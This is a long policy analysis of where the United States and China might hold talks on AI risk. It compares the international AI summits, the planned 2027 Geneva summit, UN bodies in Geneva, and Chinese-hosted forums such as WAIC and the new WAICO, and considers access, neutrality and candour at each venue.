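The host's alignment does not explain well which summit statements China and the United States signed. China signed in Britain and France, both American allies, but refused in Seoul, at a summit Britain co-hosted. The United States signed in Britain, South Korea and India but refused in France, its oldest ally. France had sought good relations with both Beijing and Washington and had co-chaired its summit with India, but Vance still did not sign.

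India is also a complicated example of a non-aligned host. It has traditionally stayed out of alliances, but its soldiers fought Chinese troops on their disputed border in 2020, and it joined the American-led Pax Silica coalition during the week of the summit. China still endorsed the New Delhi text, which suggests that Beijing did not judge these summits mainly by the host's ties to the United States.

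The change of American president explains more. Biden's officials signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and Trump had been back in office for only three weeks when Vance spoke in Paris. The Paris text promoted "inclusive and sustainable" AI, language the new administration disliked in many other settings. But the president's party can't be the whole explanation, because the same administration signed in New Delhi a year later, even though Kratsios said there that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

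The agenda had also changed. BAKOM (2026), a paper from Switzerland's communications office, traces the shift from security risks at Bletchley to the uses of AI at the Paris summit, where France also wanted to present itself as a centre of innovation. The organisers in New Delhi focused mainly on adoption and development. More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration there, about three times as many as had signed at Bletchley. Because it was built around voluntary initiatives, an American official could reject global governance in a speech and still sign it without contradicting himself.

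Still, the United States declined to sign in Paris despite the softer agenda, and China had signed at Bletchley despite a hard one. The specific content of each text probably mattered more than its subject. China accepted a general warning about catastrophe but not a plan for defining thresholds, and the Trump administration accepted voluntary cooperation on adoption but not the Paris language. This explanation is plausible but far from proven, since only two of the eight decisions were refusals.

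Hosts had more influence over who came and who took part in drafting. Sunak could have left China out and chose not to. India probably also benefited from its importance to Washington, which was courting it as a trade and technology partner and had reason not to embarrass it. That kind of influence comes from being useful to one of the two powers and has little to do with neutrality.

None of the four summits is known to have produced a bilateral agreement on AI between the United States and China. Both countries sent representatives, but so did dozens of other governments, and the hosts were seeking a text for all of them. Biden and Xi made their bilateral AI commitments on the sidelines of APEC summits instead.

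### What Switzerland plans

The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, the city's exhibition centre, according to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government's two priorities are to use AI for prosperity that everyone shares and to make its use trustworthy, responsible and safe. It has left room in the plan to respond to developments in the technology. The United Arab Emirates will host the next summit, in 2028.

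Switzerland asked to host the summit. The Federal Council, its seven-member cabinet, announced in June 2025 that it intended to host, after one of its members, Albert Rösti, had raised the idea in Paris. Swiss officials then prepared the bid with India, and President Guy Parmelin confirmed it in New Delhi in February 2026. Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have asked Switzerland to host the summit as a way of helping them talk to each other.

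Rösti's ministry, which is responsible for communications, leads the preparations with the foreign ministry. In August 2026 the cabinet appointed Fabiola Gianotti to coordinate the preparations. Gianotti is a physicist who ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, for ten years. CERN has long brought together scientists from rival countries, although it ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 over the war in Ukraine.

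The main event will cost about CHF 6 million, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Council also promises that sponsors' contributions will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. This rule is sensible if American AI companies offer money, because Chinese guests might otherwise suspect them of buying influence. The announcement names no sponsors.

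Swiss officials are consulting widely before the summit. In April 2026, about 40 people from government, business, universities and civil society discussed its possible aims at a workshop in Zurich (Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026)). The organisers have since opened a programme of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva". One of these, a conference near Lausanne in November, examined how countries like Switzerland could depend less on American and Chinese AI (C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026)), rather than how to reconcile the two powers.

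The published plans do not include a guest list, a negotiating text or a separate track for the United States and China. The cabinet says it aims to develop "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches", which could mean almost anything from a declaration to research projects.

Some Swiss politicians want a more ambitious summit. Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, reported in October that members of parliament from every party group wanted it to focus on global AI risks. The cabinet has given mixed signals. In mid-November it opposed a motion for international rules on severe AI risks, though it partly shared the motion's aim (Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026)). Less than two weeks later, Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, wrote that the cabinet was recommending a motion, apparently a different one, that had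 support from all party groups. He thought ministers had become more ambitious after early hesitation (Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*).

Andrey's proposals are more specific than the cabinet's. He wants Geneva to become the place where countries negotiate rules for the most dangerous AI, as they negotiate rules for large banks in Basel. He also wants a Swiss cybersecurity institute to test AI models and produce results that other countries would accept. He compares this to the work of the Spiez Laboratory, which analyses chemical and biological agents.

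A neutral testing body would address a real Chinese concern, because Chinese companies might not have to accept American test results. But it would still need access to the models. Cai's objection to inspecting weights and training data would apply to Swiss inspectors as well as American ones, and American companies might also not want to show a foreign laboratory how their best models work.

### How Swiss officials describe their role

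In diplomacy, "good offices" means helping two sides meet without taking part in the substance of their talks. Switzerland has offered such help for generations, but its officials have described the Geneva AI summit in broader terms. Thomas Schneider, the ambassador who helps lead the preparations, told the New Delhi summit that the Swiss would "only be the facilitators, trying to build bridges" (Schneider (2026), in *From New Delhi to Geneva*). He promised pragmatic solutions and said the Swiss would build on existing institutions rather than duplicate them. In the speech, he did not mention the United States or China or use the phrase "good offices".

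Parmelin's language in New Delhi was more political. He called Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism", according to Swissinfo (2026). He urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers would not control AI governance, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. This makes Switzerland an advocate for smaller states as well as a host, and the two roles may conflict if Washington and Beijing want to settle something between themselves.

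Swiss officials are open about their national interest in hosting the summit, which, like Singapore's, favours neither the United States nor China. The Swiss government's *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026) says that the summit will strengthen the country's position in digital policy and consolidate its role in AI research. It will also help Geneva, whose economy and standing depend partly on its UN agencies and diplomatic missions. The cabinet had already approved CHF 269 million to support Geneva's international role, a Swiss official said in Digital Watch's *Welcome address* (2025).

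Switzerland has a stronger claim to neutrality than any previous host. It belongs to neither NATO nor the European Union, and it has had a free-trade agreement with China since 2014. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have given 18 close partners almost unrestricted access to advanced AI chips, and Switzerland was not among them. Trump's officials scrapped the rule before it took effect, but because of the omission a Chinese official would find it hard to call Switzerland part of the American chip blockade.

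Its stated principles are less neutral. The February announcement included the phrase "rules-based international order", which senior Chinese diplomats have rejected as a name for rules made by a few Western countries. It also emphasised international law and fundamental rights. Schneider promoted the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy. He had led the negotiations on it, which included the United States but not China.

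In July 2026, Rösti announced the summit's dates at a UN meeting in Geneva. He was speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 governments that Switzerland chaired that year, and he warned of arbitrary surveillance and disinformation (La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026)). China is not a member of the coalition, and the Trump administration had announced in January that the United States would leave it.

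Switzerland can hold these commitments and still be a fair host, but they could cause trouble if they reach the summit's text. Chinese officials might object to language on human rights, and American officials to anything resembling global governance. The theme the cabinet chose in August avoids both problems. It would be easy for both governments to endorse, as the New Delhi declaration was, but it might commit them to as little as that declaration did.

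## United Nations bodies in Geneva

In July 2026, almost a year before the Swiss summit, the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same exhibition centre. Switzerland hosted that meeting too, but the General Assembly had ordered it and two UN ambassadors ran it. A government's willingness to take part therefore depended more on its view of the UN than of Switzerland.

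Several UN bodies and meetings in Geneva deal with AI, and they could be useful to the United States and China in different ways.

| Body or meeting | Work on AI | Possible use to the two powers |
|---|---|---|
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Sets technical standards; runs the yearly AI for Good summit | Common methods for testing models |
| UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) | Studies weapons and security; holds a conference on military AI | Discussion of military AI outside formal negotiations |
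| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Lets governments, companies and others exchange views on civilian AI | An occasion that officials from both can attend without a bilateral invitation |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Publishes a yearly assessment by 40 experts | Findings that neither government wrote |

Only the ITU and UNIDIR have their headquarters in Geneva. The Dialogue moves to New York in May 2027, and the panel's members live all over the world.

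The Dialogue covers only civilian AI, which seriously limits its usefulness for US–China talks on AI risk. The agreements that Biden and Xi reached in Lima and Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen both concerned weapons.

### Three minutes each

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In the main sessions, governments took turns at a lectern. Most had three minutes before the organisers' system switched off the microphone.

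China sent its minister of industry and information technology, Li Lecheng. In the UN transcript *Setting the Scene*, Li called the UN the "primary channel" for governing AI and said that Chinese open-source models such as DeepSeek's had made AI cheaper to adopt. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke the next day. She said that voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security agile enough to work, and offered to share American AI with partner countries. Her statement ends mid-sentence in the UN transcript *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, apparently because her time had run out.

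Neither speaker mentioned the other's country or proposed anything to it. Both were addressing the other attendees, including many governments that were deciding whose AI to use. The Dialogue gave the United States and China an audience to compete for, which may be part of why both attended.

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the meeting as a discussion of the risks arising from the technological gap between the AI superpowers and other countries. Saudi Arabia's minister complained that two countries held 90% of the world's computing power for AI. Such governments see American and Chinese dominance itself as the problem, and a bilateral deal on frontier risk would do little to reduce it.

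This difference in priorities had already appeared during the preparations. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, meaning help for poorer countries with skills, data and computing power. Most other groups put safety first.

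The meeting ended without a negotiated text. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, later published their own summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* says the summary identified four areas of "emerging convergence". The first two were that AI holds promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity, and that large divides remain, both of which the United States and China could have accepted without changing any policy.

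Thailand's digital minister used his three minutes to offer his country as a "trusted convener", "the common ground where all can come together", and a testing ground for AI rules. The offer had some precedent, since American and Chinese experts had met in Thailand in 2024 to discuss military AI. Neither country seems to have responded publicly.

### The scientific panel

The General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue together in August 2025 (United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). Yoshua Bengio, who also helps convene the scientists' dialogues, chairs the panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. Members serve three-year terms in their personal capacity. Two are from the United States and two are from China, including Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business.

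The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before presenting it in Geneva. Tanner and colleagues highlight its estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The panel also found that the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind.

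The panel's co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. The Singapore Consensus had kept American and Chinese researchers together by following a similar rule. In Geneva, however, the rule did not keep politics out of the presentation. Song Haitao, the other Chinese member, presented the findings on governance. He named only one country, China, and said its cooperation with the UN helped developing countries. He also said that open-source AI embodied the UN's values. China's industry minister made much the same case for open-source models later that day.

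### AI for Good and the UNIDIR conference

The ITU's AI for Good summit opened on 7 July, while the Dialogue was still in session. The summit is part trade fair and part technical conference. The ITU organises it with some 50 other UN bodies, and the Swiss government co-convenes it. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, succeeded Houlin Zhao of China as ITU secretary-general in 2023.

The ITU's most useful work for the United States and China is probably on testing AI models. According to Tanner and colleagues, a workshop on 8 July drew on an ITU study group's efforts to develop benchmarks for these models. CAICT, the Chinese institute that has compared AI frameworks with Singapore, used the summit to launch an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation methods. An ITU standard might satisfy Chinese critics of American-defined tests. But participants in the Brookings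 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the two countries might adopt different standards for AI agents.

The summit also gave companies a formal role through the new AI for Good Global Commission, which brings together about 44 heads of state, UN officials and business leaders, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The executives whom Tanner and colleagues name all work for American or Canadian companies. The commission has chosen to focus on the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, so it is unlikely to become a forum on frontier risk.

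UNIDIR, the disarmament institute, had held its Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics in Geneva the month before. R. David Edelman and Xiao Qian, from the two sides of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, spoke on the same stage. On a Brookings podcast with Ryan Hass afterwards, Edelman said he had sensed a lot of anxiety in the room about where the US–China security relationship was heading. He and Xiao could at least show other governments that some Americans and Chinese were talking.

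UNIDIR provided an audience for a relationship that Brookings and Tsinghua had built over seven years. A public panel is a poor place to try out a new idea, but UNIDIR can take up military AI without asking governments to negotiate, which neither the Dialogue nor a formal disarmament conference can do.

### Why China prefers the UN

Chinese officials have explained their preference consistently. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, a speech launching the Dialogue, Ma (2025) began with sovereign equality, saying that every country should take part in decisions about AI regardless of its size or wealth, and that developing countries deserved a greater voice. He also warned against "overstretching" national security and against AI becoming "an instrument of hegemony". Chinese officials regularly use such language about American export controls.

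China also has practical reasons to avoid smaller forums. It does not belong to the G7, whose leaders had lunch with the heads of the main Western AI companies in France in June 2026. Britain excluded China from the second day of the Bletchley Park summit. China cannot be excluded from talks at the UN, where many member states are friendly to it.

Friendly countries can raise China's complaints for it. At the Dialogue, Zambia's ambassador spoke for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which China and Zambia launched together. She urged states not to apply "unilateral economic measures" that conflict with international law, and called for stable supply chains. China had made a similar complaint to the Americans on its own in the 2024 bilateral talks. The Americans could still ignore the complaint at the UN, but it was harder to dismiss as special pleading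 by Beijing when an African ambassador made it on behalf of a group of countries.

Other Chinese remarks reflect the rivalry more openly. In a speech summarised by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026), Ambassador Jia Guide said that countries should be free to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". Ten days earlier, the United States had held a summit of its Pax Silica coalition in Washington and signed up ten new partners.

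The UN's usual priorities also suit China. When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel, China's representative asked its members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Participants in a forum focused on skills and infrastructure in poorer countries will ask few awkward questions about what Chinese laboratories are building. The same is true of American laboratories, but this has not reassured the US government.

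### Why Washington refuses

The Trump administration objects to the idea of a UN role as well as to particular proposals. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that American officials opposed the idea in the Security Council the day before the Dialogue was launched in September 2025. In New Delhi five months later, Kratsios said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

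The administration also thinks that China has too much influence in such bodies. In its AI Action Plan, quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), it complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The worry has some basis, since Chinese companies have proposed such standards at the ITU.

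American doubts predate the Trump administration, though. *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024) describes a confidential paper, obtained by Lynch, in which Biden's officials called it "premature" to create new UN mechanisms for AI. They wanted the UN to work through its existing agencies. The Trump administration has turned this disagreement about timing and design into one of principle.

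The General Assembly's vote on 12 February 2026 to appoint the scientific panel was the clearest test of opinion. The American representative requested the recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

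### Neutral to one side, captured to the other

An official in Beijing could see that vote as proof that the UN is neutral, because almost everybody supported the panel, while one in Washington could conclude that the United States will always lose there.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, gave the second official more evidence when he spoke in Shanghai that July. According to a UN transcript, he thanked China for bringing people together and called Xi's 2023 initiative on AI governance "a very strong message of Chinese commitment and leadership". He described China's proposed AI organisation as the initiative's "natural development". Secretaries-general usually praise their hosts, and Guterres may have meant little more than to be polite. But American officials regard the organisation as a rival to their own plans, and the head of a neutral body had praised the initiative that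 led to it.

The evidence that China has captured these bodies is still weak. One of the Dialogue's two chairs was the ambassador of Estonia, a NATO member, and the other came from El Salvador, which joined Pax Silica in June 2026. The United Nations' *Panel Members* shows that at least eleven of the 40 scientists work for American universities or technology companies, though most of them are citizens of other countries. Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind and Salesforce each have somebody on the panel. A suspicious reader in Beijing could use the same list to argue that American institutions dominate the panel.

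Chinese institutions do not appear to have made that argument publicly. Fudan University (2026) published a favourable account of the report that highlighted its two Chinese authors. Ukraine made the most specific complaint about an individual member, abstaining in February because the Russian expert works for a state-owned bank. Governments can evidently distrust a UN body for reasons unrelated to the US–China rivalry.

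For now, the UN does not meet the definition of a neutral host because the United States does not accept it as one. The US position depends more on who governs in Washington than on the UN's membership, which has hardly changed in twenty years.

### Too many members, too slow, too few companies

Even a sympathetic American administration would find these bodies awkward for talks on frontier AI risk. The UN has 193 members, so it has to give time to many governments that have no frontier models and reasonably want to discuss other issues. Delegates who speak for three minutes each cannot settle what counts as a dangerous capability.

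The slow pace of formal negotiations is a worse problem. If the panel is right about how fast AI agents improve, the length of the tasks they can handle will double about two or three times between its yearly reports. Formal negotiations take much longer than a year. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, and Guterres was still asking them for a ban in July 2026. Edelman told Hass that national governments already struggle to keep up with AI and that international organisations "might have even more trouble". People in Beijing had told him they had the same worry about their own government.

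Edelman also objected that "intergovernmental" usually means companies and civil society are not invited. That arrangement suits talks on nuclear weapons, which states control, but private companies build frontier AI. At the UNIDIR conference, he heard people call for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites. He thought the idea had "great clarity", but pointed out that no government has a monopoly on AI.

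The July meetings partly answer this complaint. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026) records that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke at the Dialogue and called for cooperation between governments, companies and others. But the Dialogue could be so open because nobody was negotiating anything. If governments negotiated binding rules at the UN, many would want to exclude the companies, and the negotiators would lose access to the people who know most about the models.

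Funding and mandates are also uncertain. Trump has cut American funding for UN bodies and ordered withdrawals from several. The United States is due to leave UNESCO, which coordinates the Dialogue's secretariat with the ITU, at the end of December 2026. Tanner and colleagues note that the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue.

### What the UN can still do

Some UN work involves only a small group of members, which is one reply to the complaint that the UN has too many. Edelman, who spent years with a UN group of governmental experts on cybersecurity, explained that experts in such a group look for common understandings, which governments can then adopt or ignore. In 2013, 2015 and 2021, groups of 15 to 25 countries, always including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on reports about how states should behave in cyberspace. A group failed to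 agree in 2017. A similar group on AI incidents would be small enough to work, though the US government would have to want it.

UN meetings can also give American and Chinese officials cover to talk informally while both are in Geneva, without announcing a summit. Xiao (2026), in *China's vision for global AI governance*, mentions attending "several closed-door policy dialogues" there in early July, which suggests that private discussions take place around these events. She does not say who else attended, and nobody has reported a meeting between Strickland and the Chinese delegation. APEC summits gave the two presidents similar cover, but a working-level adviser at the Dialogue had neither the presidents' authority nor their deadline.

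The scientific panel could give both countries shared facts. In a release about the report, the United Nations said governments make decisions with "often conflicting sources of evidence", and American and Chinese officials disagreed about the evidence for runaway AI in 2024. If both sides accepted the panel's account of what current systems can do, they could spend less time arguing about whether the danger is real. One encouraging sign is that, according to participants in the Brookings discussion, the risk categories in the *International AI Safety Report* now appear in Chinese AI law.

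But the Trump administration voted against the panel's appointment, so American negotiators are unlikely to cite its report in talks. Its findings may still reach them through American scientists or Track II experts, who can use the panel's estimates without White House approval.

American officials have left a little room for cooperation. Jacob Helberg of the State Department said in June 2026 that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but he also saw potential benefits in coordinating with other countries on threats to computer systems and physical infrastructure. He was speaking mainly of partner countries, but American and Chinese experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue worry about the same threats. Washington might accept a technical exchange at the ITU if it were not presented as governance.

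### No US–China understanding so far

As of early December 2026, no US–China understanding on AI risk is known to have come out of the Dialogue, the scientific panel, the ITU or UNIDIR. The two governments have come closest at the General Assembly in New York, where China co-sponsored the first resolution on AI, a US proposal, in March 2024 and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building that July. Both resolutions are non-binding and deal with civilian AI, but they show that the two governments could cooperate modestly through the UN when both wanted to.

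The participants in the Brookings discussion did not expect the General Assembly to achieve much in September 2026 unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents involving freely downloadable models. They thought the UN could not do much about frontier risk without a bilateral understanding, and could not be expected to produce one. American and Chinese negotiators discussed an alert system in New York that month, but they did so outside the UN.

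## Dialogues held in Beijing and Shanghai

China also hosts talks on AI. The largest gathering is the World AI Conference (WAIC), a combined trade fair and political meeting held in Shanghai every year since 2018. Americans and Chinese also hold smaller, unofficial dialogues in Chinese cities. A Chinese host can bring in people who rarely travel abroad, but American guests have more reason to worry about what they say and bring with them.

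### Who came to the World AI Conference

The 2025 conference opened three days after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and his government released its own 13-point plan for global AI governance. Western speakers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt. The US government stayed away. Paul Triolo, an American analyst of Chinese technology, told *Wired* that Elon Musk's xAI was the only major American laboratory to send staff. But an Anthropic researcher signed the statement from the scientists' dialogue in Shanghai that week.

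Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference for the first time in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that five ministries, including the foreign ministry, organised the conference with Shanghai's government, and that officials had promised more than 1,400 guests and 140 forums. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) describes a decline in American representation over the years and notes that none of the prominent Western speakers from earlier conferences was there. Thome includes Henry Kissinger, who died in 2023, among those speakers, but the absence of Schmidt, Hinton and Musk is still striking.

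Several of the Americans who attended were independent specialists, such as Triolo and Samm Sacks. They could question Chinese developers but had no control over how American companies test their models. By contrast, American companies attended the Shaikh Group's 2023 meetings in Geneva, but the big Chinese companies did not.

### What visitors heard about safety

Much of the discussion of AI risk takes place at smaller events around the main conference. In 2025 Concordia AI held a day-long safety forum where Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell spoke. Its founder, Brian Tse, told *Wired* that a visitor could have spent the whole week at safety events. Sacks wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that officials and academics at the 2026 conference used "careful language on stage", while participants in the smaller sessions discussed how to govern AI agents in more depth. They asked, for example, whether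 agents should be legally liable and what standards should apply when agents from different countries interact.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the private conversations. Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, heard from people close to Chinese regulators that "safety" mainly meant security and control of information. Developers treated safety as complying with government rules. He concluded that proposals about loss of control would get little support in China, and that Americans would do better to suggest joint work against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI.

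Triolo went to the same conference and was more optimistic. He thought Chinese thinking about safety had changed greatly in a year, and described a growing network of institutions that test models, led by the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Xi's speech supports him to some extent. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that the speech contained Xi's first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI, although she was unsure whether he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it. Both visitors could be right if the president and some laboratories have moved faster than the regulators, but an outsider would find that hard to learn from the speeches alone.

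The most practical idea Graylin heard came from a session on cooperation over artificial general intelligence. The speakers argued that the two countries could manage without a shared rulebook if they had a common vocabulary for incidents, a standard form for reporting them and agreed thresholds for urgency. Their model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies used to avoid collisions and misunderstandings while remaining adversaries. There is no sign that the session influenced the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed two months later to set up.

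Holding the conference in China did not make the Chinese participants less suspicious. Graylin's contacts said they were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Their most frequent request was that Washington remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. Several argued that if Americans really cared about safety, they would allow Chinese laboratories more computing power, because those without enough are more likely to skimp on testing. This argument serves the companies' interests, but testing does require computing power.

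### A World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, within a year of Li's proposal and the day before the conference opened, 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in the city. Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan were among the founders. Five more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

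By early November WAICO had 38 founding members but was not yet operating. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026)), and a foreign ministry spokesperson said three days later that China was the first to do so. According to Xinhua, the spokesperson said that China would press ahead with setting up the organisation and that its work would focus on practical cooperation and building capacity in developing countries.

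That focus makes WAICO an unlikely place for talks on frontier risk. China proposed and hosts it, so the United States would hardly regard it as neutral, and no major Western democracy was among the original signatories. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise dismissed it as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China observed in DigiChina that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies had not been very successful, though she found this offer more attractive than most.

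Graylin thinks China intends WAICO to set standards and make other countries dependent on it before the UN produces anything binding, but that its programme of training and access to computing power is close to what the UN wants to do. He therefore recommends that outsiders seek observer status and take part in any work on testing standards. This is reasonable advice for countries that want to deal with both powers. Kazakhstan has already gone further, signing the WAICO agreement three weeks after it joined the American-led Pax Silica coalition.

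### Honolulu and Beijing compared

The strategic security dialogue of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations has the longest record of meetings in both countries. Its Chinese partner has always been the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies. Of the fifteen rounds since 1999, seven took place in China, six in the United States and two by video. The organisers have done without a neutral venue for more than 25 years, though the series lapsed for part of that time.

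The two most recent rounds allow a direct comparison.

| | Honolulu, March 2024 | Guiyang and Beijing, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| American participants | 10 | 11 |
| Chinese participants | 8 | 14 |
| Officials whom the visitors met | Admiral John Aquilino and other senior officials at US Indo-Pacific Command | Ma Zhaoxu, executive vice foreign minister; Lu Kang, a deputy head of the Communist Party's International Department |
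| AI among the listed topics | Yes, with technology in military modernisation | No, though cybersecurity was |
| Organiser's comment | "one of the best and most open" dialogues between the two sides | The approaching Trump–Xi meeting in South Korea made the talks more important |

In China, the Americans met people who could pass their views upwards. Ma had launched China's case for UN-led governance of AI a month earlier, and the party's International Department handles relations with foreign political parties. A meeting in Singapore or Geneva would probably not have included both men. The Chinese delegation had gained similar access in Honolulu, where it spent an afternoon with the American commander responsible for the Pacific. Each side can meet the other's officials when it visits the other's country, but neither can do so in a third country unless officials happen to be there.

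Access also depends on who is visiting and on the state of relations. American delegations in the same series met President Jiang Zemin in 2002 and Premier Wen Jiabao in 2005, when the former defence secretary William Perry was one of the dialogue's leaders. In 2025 neither American co-chair could travel, and a retired admiral, Dennis Blair, led the group. It met a senior diplomat but not a national leader.

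Chinese turnout has generally varied less than it did between the latest two rounds. According to the National Committee's figures, an average of 17 Chinese participants attended meetings in China and 14 attended meetings in the United States, and as many as 19 went to New York in 2003. The cost of the trip or the previous year's strained relations may explain the low number in Honolulu as much as any difficulty in getting permission.

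### Who can travel, and with what

Some Chinese experts have difficulty getting permission to travel abroad. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and that DeepSeek's founder had declined an invitation to the Paris summit. Holding talks in a third country might therefore not help to reach the people who run China's best laboratories. Officials and professors generally need approval for a trip abroad, and a junior researcher is less likely than a famous one to get a place on the delegation. If the talks are in Beijing or Shanghai, such people can attend for an afternoon.

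American visas are another difficulty. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations held a separate dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025. It reports that both delegations asked the United States to ease conference visas for Chinese scholars of AI and semiconductors and to avoid "unjustified visa denials". Americans can often enter China without a visa for up to ten days if they are travelling on to a third country, which is long enough for most conferences.

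For Americans, the greater worry is that China could enforce its laws arbitrarily once they arrive, including by banning them from leaving. The US State Department has warned travellers of this risk. In July 2025 it emerged that China had stopped an American banker at Wells Fargo and an employee of the US Commerce Department from leaving, and the bank suspended travel to China. Neither case involved an AI meeting, but an American laboratory's lawyers would probably consider them before approving a trip.

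Chinese rules in force since July 2024 set out how state security officers may inspect electronic devices. Under American export law, taking controlled technical data abroad on a laptop can count as an export. Many companies and universities address both risks by lending travellers a clean device. That protects files, but it does little about surveillance in a hotel or meeting room, or about the knowledge an engineer carries in their head. These precautions matter far more for somebody who trains frontier models than for a retired diplomat, which may partly explain why think-tank specialists keep going to Shanghai while few people from the laboratories do.

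Some of the risk also exists outside China. The former American official who went to Thailand for talks on military AI in 2024 assumed somebody there would be gathering intelligence. Chinese security services would find it harder to search visitors or stop them from leaving in a third country, but participants can report what they hear wherever they meet.

### Guests as endorsements

Chinese hosts control the agenda and much of the publicity. This answers the complaint that Americans define the terms, but foreign guests can end up supporting Chinese policy. According to Thome, Xinhua quoted Schmidt at the 2025 conference praising the "tremendous progress" of Chinese models. His remark was reasonable, but state media presented it as a prominent American's tribute to China's success.

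The 2026 conference had a more political purpose. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quoted Kazakhstan's president and UN Secretary-General António Guterres in support of WAICO. Guterres had also said that a handful of countries or companies should not govern AI. His warning could apply to China as well as to the United States, but in an article celebrating a Chinese initiative, it reads as a criticism of Washington. Xi attacked the "overextension of the concept of national security" in his speech, DW reported, which is a familiar Chinese complaint about chip controls. An American official in the audience would have had to listen politely or object publicly.

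Organisers can reduce this problem by keeping their meeting separate from the conference. The digital economy dialogue did so in Beijing, where the two delegations negotiated and published their own text. The text included positions that a Chinese host might not have chosen alone, such as an acknowledgement that China's restrictions on rare earth exports could reduce its market share.

### Candour

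The evidence about where people speak most freely is anecdotal and comes mainly from organisers' summaries and from visitors who do not name their contacts. The National Committee praises the openness of the Honolulu round in a single sentence, and organisers have a reason to speak well of their own events.

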